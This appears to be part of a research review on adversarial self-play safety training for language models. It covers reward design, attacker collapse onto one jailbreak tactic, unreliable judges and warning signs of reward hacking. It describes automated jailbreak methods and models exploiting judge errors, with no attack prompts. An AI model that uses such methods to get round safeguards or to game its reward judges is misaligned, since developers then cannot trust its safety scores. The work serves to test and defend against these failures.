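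Self-RedTeam's faithfulness bonus encourages the attacker to stay close to the seed prompt. With all reward sizes set to 1, a faithful attack that the defender refuses earns 0, while a rewrite that drifts into a harmless question earns −2 if the defender answers it. A near-copy of the seed avoids that risk. If the defender refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, a near-copy of a harmful seed earns as much as the most inventive disguise.

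This is a prediction based on the reward, not an experimental result. A related failure did occur in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, where attackers in multi-turn training often answered the harmful request themselves.

That method's prompt score, which discourages bare copies of the seed, also gives the attacker more to learn from when attacks fail. If every attack in a group fails equally, the prompt score alone determines the update. The attacker then keeps training, but it learns to write prompts that GPT-4.1 rates as well-made attacks, whether or not they would work on the defender.

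One run suggests that such extra scores can help an attacker start learning. Against GPT-4.1, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on none of the test requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, and on 0.5% of those from HarmBench. At a 0.5% success rate, only 4% of groups of eight would be mixed under yes-or-no rewards. This attacker also received a score for its private reasoning, which fell to zero if the model decided against doing the task. That score started close to zero and began to rise after about ten steps. The trained attacker succeeded on 79.1% of the AdvBench requests and 71.0% of the HarmBench ones. The ablations don't remove the extra scores, so we don't know how much each contributed.

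### When one trick keeps working

A fixed defender creates the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort their attackers' prompts into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics (the number of equally common tactics that would give the same spread) was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play.

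The formula for the best attacker under a KL penalty helps to explain the collapse. If one tactic works 90% of the time and another 85%, the 4-point gap between a success and a refusal in Self-RedTeam makes their average rewards differ by 0.2. At $\beta = 0.01$, this multiplies the odds of the better tactic over the other by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Training stops far short of that optimum, but the reward pushes the attacker towards it while the defender stays the same. If the defender learns to refuse the better tactic, that tactic loses its advantage and the reward favours another.

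An attacker with one reliable trick also gets little training signal. At a 99% success rate, only 8% of groups are mixed, the same share as at 1%. If the defender then learned to refuse the trick, the attacker could go directly from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing, with few other tactics left in its samples.

Training both players doesn't always prevent this. The attackers in *Learning to Attack and Defend* settled on a narrow set of framings even though their defenders were learning. The paper suggests this narrowness may explain why the finished defenders resisted about 98% of WildGuardTest's attacks but failed on 24% to 26% of the older jailbreaks in DAN.

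### Giving the attacker a better start

One remedy is to train the attacker on worked examples before the game starts, as Wen and colleagues do in MAGIC. The harmful examples disguise 440 plain requests from SorryBench in 20 styles, such as role-play and persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning that leads from each request to its disguise.

The ablation replaces the warmed-up attacker with the base model, which also lacks the explicit reasoning step. All figures are percentages for defenders trained from Qwen2.5-7B.

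| Attacker | WildJailbreak, ASR | WildJailbreak, benign compliance | XSTest, benign compliance | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Warm-up (full MAGIC) | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

Without the warm-up, the defender was safer on disguised requests but refused more harmless ones and wrote worse ordinary answers. So the warm-up improved the balance between safety and helpfulness without improving safety itself. One possible reason is that about 70% of the warm-up examples are disguised benign prompts, which teach the attacker to write the kind of prompt that discourages needless refusal. A warm-up on harmful examples alone would test this.

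Wen and colleagues also report that the attacker later combined styles that the warm-up had taught separately. They show this through selected examples, so it isn't clear how often it happened. They add that what the attacker explores is highly sensitive to the warm-up.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* uses a curriculum instead of worked examples. The attacker first trains against a frozen model, then against a defender that is also learning. According to the paper, when both start untrained, the defender dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. A capable attacker also helps the defender learn, because a defender that withstands every attack from the start gets identical rewards and learns nothing from them.

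The paper tested this with three runs of each version, all lasting 300 steps. The table gives mean ASRs in percent, with standard deviations.

| Test | With curriculum | Without curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 7.1 ± 1.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 32.1 ± 16.9 |
| DAN | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

All four averages are better with the curriculum, and XSTest compliance hardly changed. But the largest gap, on WildJailbreak, is only about one standard error, while the smaller gap on HarmBench is about two. The wide spread on WildJailbreak may also matter, since it would fit a process in which some attackers find successful attacks early and others don't.

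Removing an attacker's safety training does not replace training it to attack. Against GPT-4.1, the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 33.0% of HarmBench requests in a single turn, compared with 25.5% for a version without safety training and 79.5% for the trained attacker.

### Closing off the easy attacks

Yun and colleagues deal with the one-trick attacker by changing its target. Their method, Active Attacks, works in rounds:

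1. The attacker trains against the target for a set number of steps and stores every prompt whose score passes a threshold.
2. The target writes a refusal to each stored prompt, under an instruction to refuse, and then trains on those pairs.
3. The attacker returns to its starting weights and begins the next round with an empty memory.
4. After the last round, the target trains on the prompts from all rounds together.

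Attacks that worked in one round earn little reward in the next, so the attacker has to look for harder ones. Resetting the attacker to its starting weights matters because it might otherwise begin the new round specialised in a trick that no longer works. The starting model succeeds less often, but its prompts are more varied.

The next table shows how well four target models, on average, withstood attacks after training on each attacker's prompts. REINFORCE and PPO are standard reinforcement learning methods. GFlowNet (generative flow network) training teaches the attacker to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, so that it doesn't concentrate on the best one.

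| How the attacker trained | Attacks withstood |
|---|---|
| No attacker, original target | 39.6% |
| REINFORCE | 81.5% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

Active Attacks added about 6% to the training time. In a direct exchange, its attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against the target hardened with the plain GFlowNet, which succeeded 0.07% of the time in the other direction. (The abstract presents these figures as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, but they measure different attackers against different targets.)

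This is strong evidence that the plain GFlowNet had missed many prompts that the judge classifies as harmful. However, the judge, Llama Guard 2, also rewarded the harmless questions described earlier. Some of the additional prompts may therefore fit the judge's categories without exposing real weaknesses.

### Telling failed attacks apart

Another remedy is to reward attacks for how close they came. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, describe Safety Self-Play, in which one model plays both roles and a judge scores each answer from 1 for a refusal or safe redirection to 5 for full compliance. The attacker's reward is

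$$R_A = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{4},$$

and the defender's is $1 - R_A$.

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed fully, 15% draw out a slightly unsafe answer that scores 2, and the rest fail. About 8% of groups of eight attacks would have mixed rewards under a yes-or-no reward, compared with 75% under the graded reward.

As with partly drifted prompts, though, GRPO gives a single score of 2 among seven refusals the same advantage, +2.6, as a single complete success. This helps if slightly unsafe answers are a step towards fully harmful ones. But if the judge mistakenly gives a plain refusal a 2, the attacker learns from that error as strongly as from a complete success. Neither Wang and colleagues nor *Learning to Attack and Defend* runs an ablation that replaces graded scores with yes-or-no verdicts, so the benefit of grading is plausible but unmeasured.

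The pairwise judge that Paulus and colleagues use in AdvGame can also rank two failed attacks on a harmful seed, because it picks the answer that complies more even if both are refusals. A refusal that reveals slightly more can therefore guide the next update. If neither refusal complies more, the choice is arbitrary. Random choices should roughly cancel over many pairs, but a consistent preference for, say, longer refusals would train the attacker to elicit longer refusals.

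Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable in AdvGame, with the defender's validation reward declining during training, while all twelve ablation runs in *Learning to Attack and Defend* were stable. The two systems differ in their judges, rewards and training methods, so groups without a learning signal are only one possible cause of AdvGame's instability.

### Rewarding variety

A developer can also reward the attacker directly for varied attacks. In the experiments by Yun and colleagues, PPO with a novelty reward produced targets that withstood only 1.4 points more attacks than those from REINFORCE, which is less than the variation between runs. The GFlowNet did better, but it too could settle on one theme, as in the paper's example of three near-identical requests about finding where someone lives. Yun and colleagues conclude that diversity objectives alone are not enough to move an attacker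 beyond easy attacks.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* also reports limited success with methods that keep word choice unpredictable. An adaptive entropy bonus increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. A second method stabilised the entropy but left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can express one trick in thousands of ways, so its wording can vary while its strategy stays the same. The paper proposes rewarding strategies that differ from those in earlier attacks, or in other attacks from the same group, but doesn't test this.

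Wang and colleagues are more optimistic. Their attacker is trained without a diversity reward, yet its diversity scores are within 0.005 of those of Jailbreak-R1, which was trained with one, on all six target models. They take this as evidence that training the attacker and defender together is enough to produce varied strategies.

The measure is too weak to support that conclusion. It is based on self-BLEU, which looks for word sequences that the prompts share, so one trick in many wordings would get a high score for variety. The comparison also lacks a version of the same attacker trained against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues include that comparison and a classification by tactic, so they provide better evidence that a learning defender increases variety. The narrow attackers in *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggest that the effect isn't reliable.

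### Replaying hard cases

Safety Self-Play also keeps a record of past failures. When an attack earns too little, the system stores the harmful request behind it. When the defender's answer earns too little, it stores the attack prompt. Later batches mix some of these cases with new ones. Each case $i$ has a priority of

$$(1 - \bar{r}_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}},$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is its latest reward, $n_i$ is how often it has been replayed, $N$ is the number of stored cases and $c$ sets the weight on neglected cases. With 100 cases and $c = 0.5$, a case with a reward of 0.25 and nine replays has a priority of 1.09. A case with a reward of 0.5 and no replays has 1.57, so it comes first although it is easier. After each replay the system updates the reward, and it drops the case once the reward is high enough.

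Replay helps the defender when the attacker stalls, because the defender can keep training on old attacks that worked. This also discourages it from forgetting how to resist tricks the attacker has abandoned. The benefit to the attacker is less certain. Replay gives it more attempts at the requests where it fails most, but these are also the least likely to produce a mixed group, so the attacker needs graded scores to learn much from them.

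In the ablation by Wang and colleagues, removing replay raised the ASR in all 24 combinations of four models and six attack methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR succeeded 5.5% of the time without replay and 2.4% with it. The undefended model's rate was 80.4%, so the other parts of the system account for most of the improvement. The evidence for the priority formula is weaker. Wang and colleagues report that the full system always had the lowest ASR, but in four of the 24 combinations the ASR was slightly lower without the formula.

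Some of the system's safety may also come from the model becoming less useful. Wang and colleagues describe training only on harmful requests, and the Qwen model's MMLU score fell from 79.5 to 72.6. The trained model refused 25.3% of the safe requests in OR-Bench, a lower rate than with the rival defences, but the paper gives no figure for the undefended model.

### What a silent attacker leaves untested

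Paulus and colleagues provide the clearest estimate of how much a stalled attacker harms training. They trained AdvGame's Qwen2.5-7B defender against a "fixed" attacker, which learned only the output format. The first three rows are attack success rates (ASRs), where lower is better, and all figures are percentages.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
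| HarmBench | 31.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 61.8 | 61.3 |
| IFBench | 29.4 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

Most of the safety gain didn't require a learning attacker. Training against a fixed attacker produced 87% of the improvement on WildJailbreak and almost all of it on HarmBench. Training the attacker as well still halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak and cut those on DAN by almost a third, with little change in usefulness. By contrast, MAGIC's frozen attacker led to a lower ASR but less helpful answers, so a stalled attacker may cause needless refusals rather than successful attacks.

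The fixed attacker also shows why a low attack success rate in training is weak evidence of safety. The reward is the same whether the attacker fails because the defender is robust, because the attacker never learned to attack well, or because it has forgotten how.

Drawing more samples from the same attacker doesn't show whether the defender can resist other attackers. If 1,000 attacks all fail, we can be about 95% confident that this attacker's success rate is below 0.3%. But that rate applies only to the prompts this attacker tends to write. A dangerous prompt that it would produce once in a million attempts would probably not appear in the sample, even if another attacker could find it easily.

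In AdvGame's results, the trained attacker succeeded on 11.3% of HarmBench requests, with ten attempts at each, against the Qwen defender it had trained with. GCG, which produces strings that AdvGame's attacker would hardly ever write, succeeded on 25.3%.

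## Telling real robustness from a degenerate outcome during training

During attacker-defender training, the attack success rate (ASR) may fall almost to zero either because the defender is robust or because training has failed in one of several ways. A second measurement can distinguish robustness from these failures.

| Why attacks stop succeeding | What to measure next |
|---|---|
| The defender is robust | Success of new attackers and unfamiliar attack methods, together with benign compliance |
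| The defender refuses everything | Benign compliance on plain and rewritten prompts |
| The attacker is weak or refuses to attack | Its ASR against the original model, and how often it refuses |
| The attacker has drifted to milder requests | Whether each prompt still asks for what its seed asked for |
| The judge misses harmful answers | Verdicts of other judges and human readers on the same answers |

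The original model is useful for testing the attacker because it stays the same throughout training. If an attacker once succeeded on 60% of requests against that model and now succeeds on 10%, the attacker has become worse. If it still succeeds on 60%, any drop in its success against the trained defender must come from the defender or from how the judge scores the defender's answers.

These causes can also occur together. For example, a defender that refuses everything gives the attacker nothing to learn from, so the attacker may weaken as well.

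### Signals to log

The next table shows how each cause should affect ten signals, measured at regular checkpoints on a fixed set of seeds. The entries are predictions from the mechanisms in earlier sections, not results from an experiment that tested them all.

| Signal | Robust defender | Blanket refusal | Weak or refusing attacker | Drift to mild requests | Judge misses harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
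| Benign compliance, plain prompts | Steady | Falls | Steady | Usually steady | Steady |
| Benign compliance, rewritten prompts | Steady | Falls, often first | Steady | May fall if labels come from the seed | Steady |
| Faithfulness | High | High | Low for refusals, high for copied seeds | Falls | High |
| Agreement with a held-out judge | High | High | High | High | Falls |
| Prompt perplexity | Fairly steady | Fairly steady | Low for stock refusals, high for gibberish | Fairly steady | Fairly steady |
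| Tactic diversity | High | Varies | Often low | Often falls | Varies |
| Attacker's KL from its reference model | Rises | Levels off | Low, or falling after a stall | Rises | Rises |
| Defender's KL from its reference model | Rises mainly on harmful prompts | Rises on benign prompts too | Stays low | Stays low | May rise on harmful prompts |
| Answer length | Varies with the request | Short and uniform | Little change | Close to ordinary answers | Little change |
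| Groups with no reward variation | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |

With yes-or-no rewards, the last signal rises in every case, so it can't identify the cause, but it shows when the attacker has little left to learn from.

Helpfulness should be plotted separately for plain and rewritten benign prompts. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the helpfulness curve covered only plain prompts and stayed high while the defenders refused more of the rewritten ones.

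Developers should also log invalid attacks separately from failed ones. *GPT-Red* gives the attacker zero reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the test, such as one in the wrong format. This discourages cheating, but a falling reward could then come from either better defenders or more invalid attacks.

### Rescoring the answers

A held-out judge is one that supplies no reward during training. Using it to check for missed harm takes four steps:

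1. Save prompts and answers from several checkpoints, including late ones, when the players have had the most time to find the judge's errors.
2. Score them with a judge from a different model family.
3. Have people read the answers on which the judges disagree, without seeing either verdict, along with a random sample of those on which they agree.
4. Plot the disagreement over training, with separate curves for answers that the training judge called harmful and harmless.

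Suppose the training judge labels 10 of 10,000 answers harmful. If people read 300 of the others at random and find no harm, about 1% of the others could still be harmful. The judge would then have missed roughly 100 harmful answers, ten times as many as it labeled. Reading the answers on which the training judge and a second judge disagree finds missed harm more efficiently, but the random sample can reveal errors that both judges make.

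The held-out judge needs testing too. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but three general language models caught only 6% to 65%. If a defender gave harmful answers to 20% of attacks and the judge caught only 6% of those answers, the measured ASR would be about 1%, apart from false alarms, because the judge missed the rest.

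The paper recommends correcting the ASR for the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. But precision falls as harmful answers become rarer, so a figure from a test set may not apply late in training. A better correction uses the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, $s$, and its false-alarm rate on harmless ones, $f$:

$$\text{true ASR} = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - f}{s - f}.$$

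The earlier judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of answers are harmful, the measured ASR is 2.98%, which the formula corrects to 1%. On a test set where half the answers are harmful, the same judge has a precision of 98%. Multiplying the measured ASR by that precision would give 2.9%, so it would barely correct the ASR.

Training can change $s$ and $f$ as well, since both depend on the kind of text the players write. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers raised a judge's rate of missed harm by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified examples and found that judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance at assessing the results of attacks. Developers therefore need new human labels for text written late in training.

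Judges can agree and still be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, describes an experiment in which the model's outputs also fooled the stronger "gold" judge meant to reveal reward hacking.

### Playing saved attackers against later defenders

In cross-play, every saved attacker faces every saved defender on the same seeds, with the same judge. The original model should be among the defenders. To compare two attackers, look at their results against one defender. To compare two defenders, look at their results against one attacker. (The cross-play results from La Malfa and colleagues changed both players at once, which made them hard to interpret.)

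Three patterns are especially informative:

- A late attacker does worse than an early one against the original model. The attacker has lost some of its ability.
- A late defender resists the latest attacker but fails against an older one. It has forgotten an earlier defence, or never learned it.
- Late defenders resist every saved attacker. They may be robust, or they may refuse everything, so each pairing also needs benign seeds.

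*FORK* (2026) alternately trained an attacker and a protective guardrail, updating each four times, and tested every attacker against every guardrail on 65 training examples. The attack success rate, averaged over the attackers, fell from 51.0% for the original guardrail to 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. The system completed between 81.5% and 85.6% of benign tasks with every guardrail, so blanket refusal does not explain the improvement.

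After its third update, the guardrail did worst against the second-round attacker, even though the latest attacker, from the fourth round, had just trained against it. A curve of only the latest attacker's success would not have shown this.

Each later attacker also improved on its predecessor against the guardrail it trained on, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points. With 65 examples, those gains are about one, three and one extra successes, so they are weak evidence that the attacker was still improving. *FORK* warns that its results describe training and do not estimate performance on new examples.

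Cross-play takes more compute than an ordinary test because the number of pairings grows quickly. Ten saved attackers and ten saved defenders make 100 pairings, which at 300 seeds per pairing require 30,000 answers. Using only the early, middle and final checkpoints of each model would require 2,700 and would still show large changes.

### Attacks absent from training

Saved attackers share a history, so they may all miss the same weakness. Developers can test for this with attack methods that neither player met in training:

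1. Choose the methods before training and keep them out of the training data and the choice of checkpoint.
2. Include methods that adapt to the defender's answers, as well as ready-made prompts.
3. Give each method the same number of attempts against the original and trained defenders.
4. Rewrite benign requests in the same styles and measure how many the defender answers.

The last step catches a defender that resists new attacks by refusing anything unusual.

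*CHASE* shows why this test matters even when the training curve looks bad. The defender improved against five kinds of attack absent from training, with its mean StrongREJECT score falling from 0.272 to 0.162 and then 0.115. Yet the training attacker's ASR rose over three rounds, from 51% to 62% and then 76%. The answers its successful attacks produced became less convincing, falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5.

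The defender therefore seems to have become safer while the ASR rose. But those scores would also fall if the defender refused more often, and CHASE trains it without benign prompts. This result therefore needs to be read alongside the defender's rate of compliance with benign prompts.

### Self-RedTeam's evidence against reward hacking

Liu and colleagues offer three lines of evidence that Self-RedTeam's defenders had not merely learned to score well with WildGuard, the judge used in training.

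One check is to change the training judge. Qwen2.5-7B was trained with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, then tested with WildGuard. It did better on eight of eleven measures than the defender trained on WildGuard's verdicts. On WildJailbreak, for example, the attack success rate was 44.1% instead of 48.9%. Since WildGuard supplied none of its reward, this defender can't have learned WildGuard's errors directly.

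But the experiment tests a different defender, so it doesn't show that the WildGuard-trained defender avoided exploiting WildGuard. It does show that the method can produce gains that carry over to another judge, though the two guards may share errors. Compliance with benign requests fell from 97.9% to 97.6% on WildJailbreak and from 96.0% to 94.9% on XSTest, and these were the only two measures that got worse. The drops are small, but part of the safety gain could come from slightly more refusal.

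A more direct test would keep the WildGuard-trained defender and change only the judge that scores it. Paulus and colleagues did something close to this when they scored the released Qwen2.5-7B version with GPT-4o. They found that ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 69.6% before training to 41.1% after it, while Liu and colleagues had measured a fall from 86.4% to 48.9%. This is good evidence that most of the measured gain on WildJailbreak is not specific to WildGuard, although GPT-4o can also be wrong.

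Further evidence comes from attacks that adapt to the defender and are scored by other judges. Liu and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier to score PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o to score X-Teaming. AutoDAN also searches for readable prompts, while X-Teaming spreads an attack over several turns. The table gives the ASR before and after training, in percentages.

| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
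|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.0 → 62.0 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0 → 80.0 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 → 66.0 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

All nine rates fell, under judges that had no part in training and against methods outside the game. This is the strongest of the three lines of evidence because it tests for judge errors and narrow training together. But X-Teaming used only 50 harmful requests, so the 7B model's drop from 44 successful attacks to 40 could easily be chance. X-Teaming also still succeeded on most requests against every trained model. These tests contain no benign requests, so the separate compliance results are needed to rule out blanket refusal.

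The remaining line of evidence relies on XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench. Liu and colleagues say that these benchmarks use their own predefined labels instead of a guard model. But those labels indicate only whether a prompt is harmful. According to the paper's appendix, a classifier decides whether the answer is harmful or a refusal. If that classifier was WildGuard, as the description of the cross-judge test suggests, this evidence is not independent of the training judge.

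In the main results, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8% after Self-RedTeam training, which contradicts the paper's claim that every model improved on all four benchmarks. The drop is small, and the trained model scored 98.4% in a separate comparison in the appendix, but the benchmarks establish less than Liu and colleagues claim.

None of the three lines includes human labels of the trained defenders' answers. Even a few hundred labels would help settle whether the judges share errors.

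### Reading Self-RedTeam's training curves

Liu and colleagues plot the diversity of the attacks, the attacker's success and faithfulness, and two win rates for the defender. One win rate measures harmlessness, and the other whether the defender refuses when it should. The curves are averages over three runs.

In self-play, the defender does poorly at first, then improves until its win rates on harmlessness and refusal are both high. The attacker succeeds less often, but its prompts stay varied. The refusal win rate helps rule out blanket refusal. If it is measured the same way as the reward's refusal term, a defender that refused everything would always win on harmlessness but would win on refusal only for harmful prompts, which are about half of the total. An evasive defender could still win on both.

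Such curves can be misleading. The defender that trained alone quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness and had a higher refusal win rate than self-play. But on WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts, the Qwen2.5-14B defender that trained alone had an ASR of 51.4%, compared with 27.2% for self-play (both without supervised fine-tuning). Each curve measures a defender against the prompts in its own run, and a fixed set of prompts becomes easier as the defender learns it. Training with AdvGame's pointwise judge similarly led to higher rewards but a less safe defender.

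The opposite happens in the run that trained only the attacker. The attacker's success stays high while its faithfulness and diversity fall, so it appears strong but covers few requests.

The training curves don't show whether the attacker is refusing to attack, so Liu and colleagues checked by sampling thousands of its prompts from the second half of training. On the three Qwen models, at most 0.11% were refusals, which rules out refusal as an explanation for their curves. On the safety-trained Llama, 25.27% were refusals. If none of those refusals succeeds as an attack, a logged attack success rate of 10% would mean that 13.4% of the real attacks succeed.

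Given identical seeds, one of two Llama checkpoints from the same kind of run refused to write attacks and the other did not. The refusing checkpoint had a lower ASR on WildJailbreak (26.2% against 33.2%) but complied with fewer benign prompts (80.8% against 84.4%). Across eight checkpoints, the ASR had a standard deviation of about eight points, so choosing a checkpoint for a small improvement would mostly be choosing by chance.

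For Qwen, the curves and final tests together make it unlikely that the defender refuses everything or that the attacker refuses to write attacks. They don't show whether the attacker stopped improving too early. Training a new attacker against the frozen defender would test that.

### Warning signs and stopping rules

Recent work has produced several warning signs of reward hacking, though mostly for a single model that trains against a fixed judge.

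In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three stronger judges checked the criteria that the first judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three reject.

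| Training judge | Medical, exploitation rate | Science, exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the medical model's score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200. By step 450 the score had lost a quarter of its gain, while the training reward was still rising. A similar measure could work for a defender. When the training judge starts rating the answers to some attack prompts as safe, a developer could count how many of those answers a held-out panel rates as harmful.

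Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no second judge. They put the criteria in the model's instructions, sampled answers, and compared how probable the same model found those answers with and without the criteria:

$$\Delta = \text{average}\,(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}).$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. As $\Delta$ rises towards zero, the model's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when it can see the criteria. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' reward. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until near the end, so it gave no signal to stop.

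This signal has been tested, but it is not a fixed threshold. A peak becomes visible only after training has passed it, so a developer would have to save checkpoints and return to an earlier one. The signal shows when the model has stopped improving by the written criteria, but not whether those criteria are right. Even with the strong judge, other judges that saw no criteria preferred the original model's answers overall.

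*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses an outlier-detection statistic called MOP as a warning sign to stop training. With GPT-4 as the judge, stopping Llama2-7B's training early on this signal substantially improved the model's win rate and also beat training with a KL penalty. The test concerned ordinary assistance, so it does not establish a MOP threshold for attacker-defender training.

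Another approach is to have a separate model inspect the training outputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces such a detector and a testbed that deliberately adds biases to the judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar experiment in which an auditor that could not see the judge flagged all six hacked runs. Models began exploiting six of the eight added biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two, so a fixed number of steps is a poor guide to when hacking will begin.

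Other signals are further from being stopping rules:

- Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the direction of weight updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. They tested this on mathematical reasoning.
- *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of hacking often appeared in a model's internal activations before its final output. It used only one reward-hacking benchmark.
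- *SimHack* (2026) predicts the onset of hacking from a few earlier runs. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack the reward. That definition makes runs comparable, but a developer would want to stop well before half the outputs were bad.

These experiments have no learning opponent. In attacker-defender training, a defender's reward can fall because its attacker has improved, and a rule designed for a fixed task might wrongly count that drop as damage to the defender. Researchers would have to measure the signals on a fixed set of attacks and test their thresholds again.

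The attacker-defender papers mostly use rules of thumb to decide when to stop training. Liu and colleagues stop at step 200 of a 300-step schedule without stating a criterion. The main run of *Learning to Attack and Defend* continues until the rewards converge, which takes about 500 steps, while helpfulness stays high. The paper doesn't give a minimum for helpfulness.

A limit on how much compliance with benign prompts the model can lose would be a reasonable addition, but it has to allow for noise. With XSTest's 250 safe prompts and compliance near 95%, two checkpoints can differ by about four points by chance if their errors are independent. Stopping after any one-point drop would cause many false alarms. A developer could wait for a larger drop, or one that persists over several checkpoints, before stopping, but how much loss is acceptable depends on how the model will be used.
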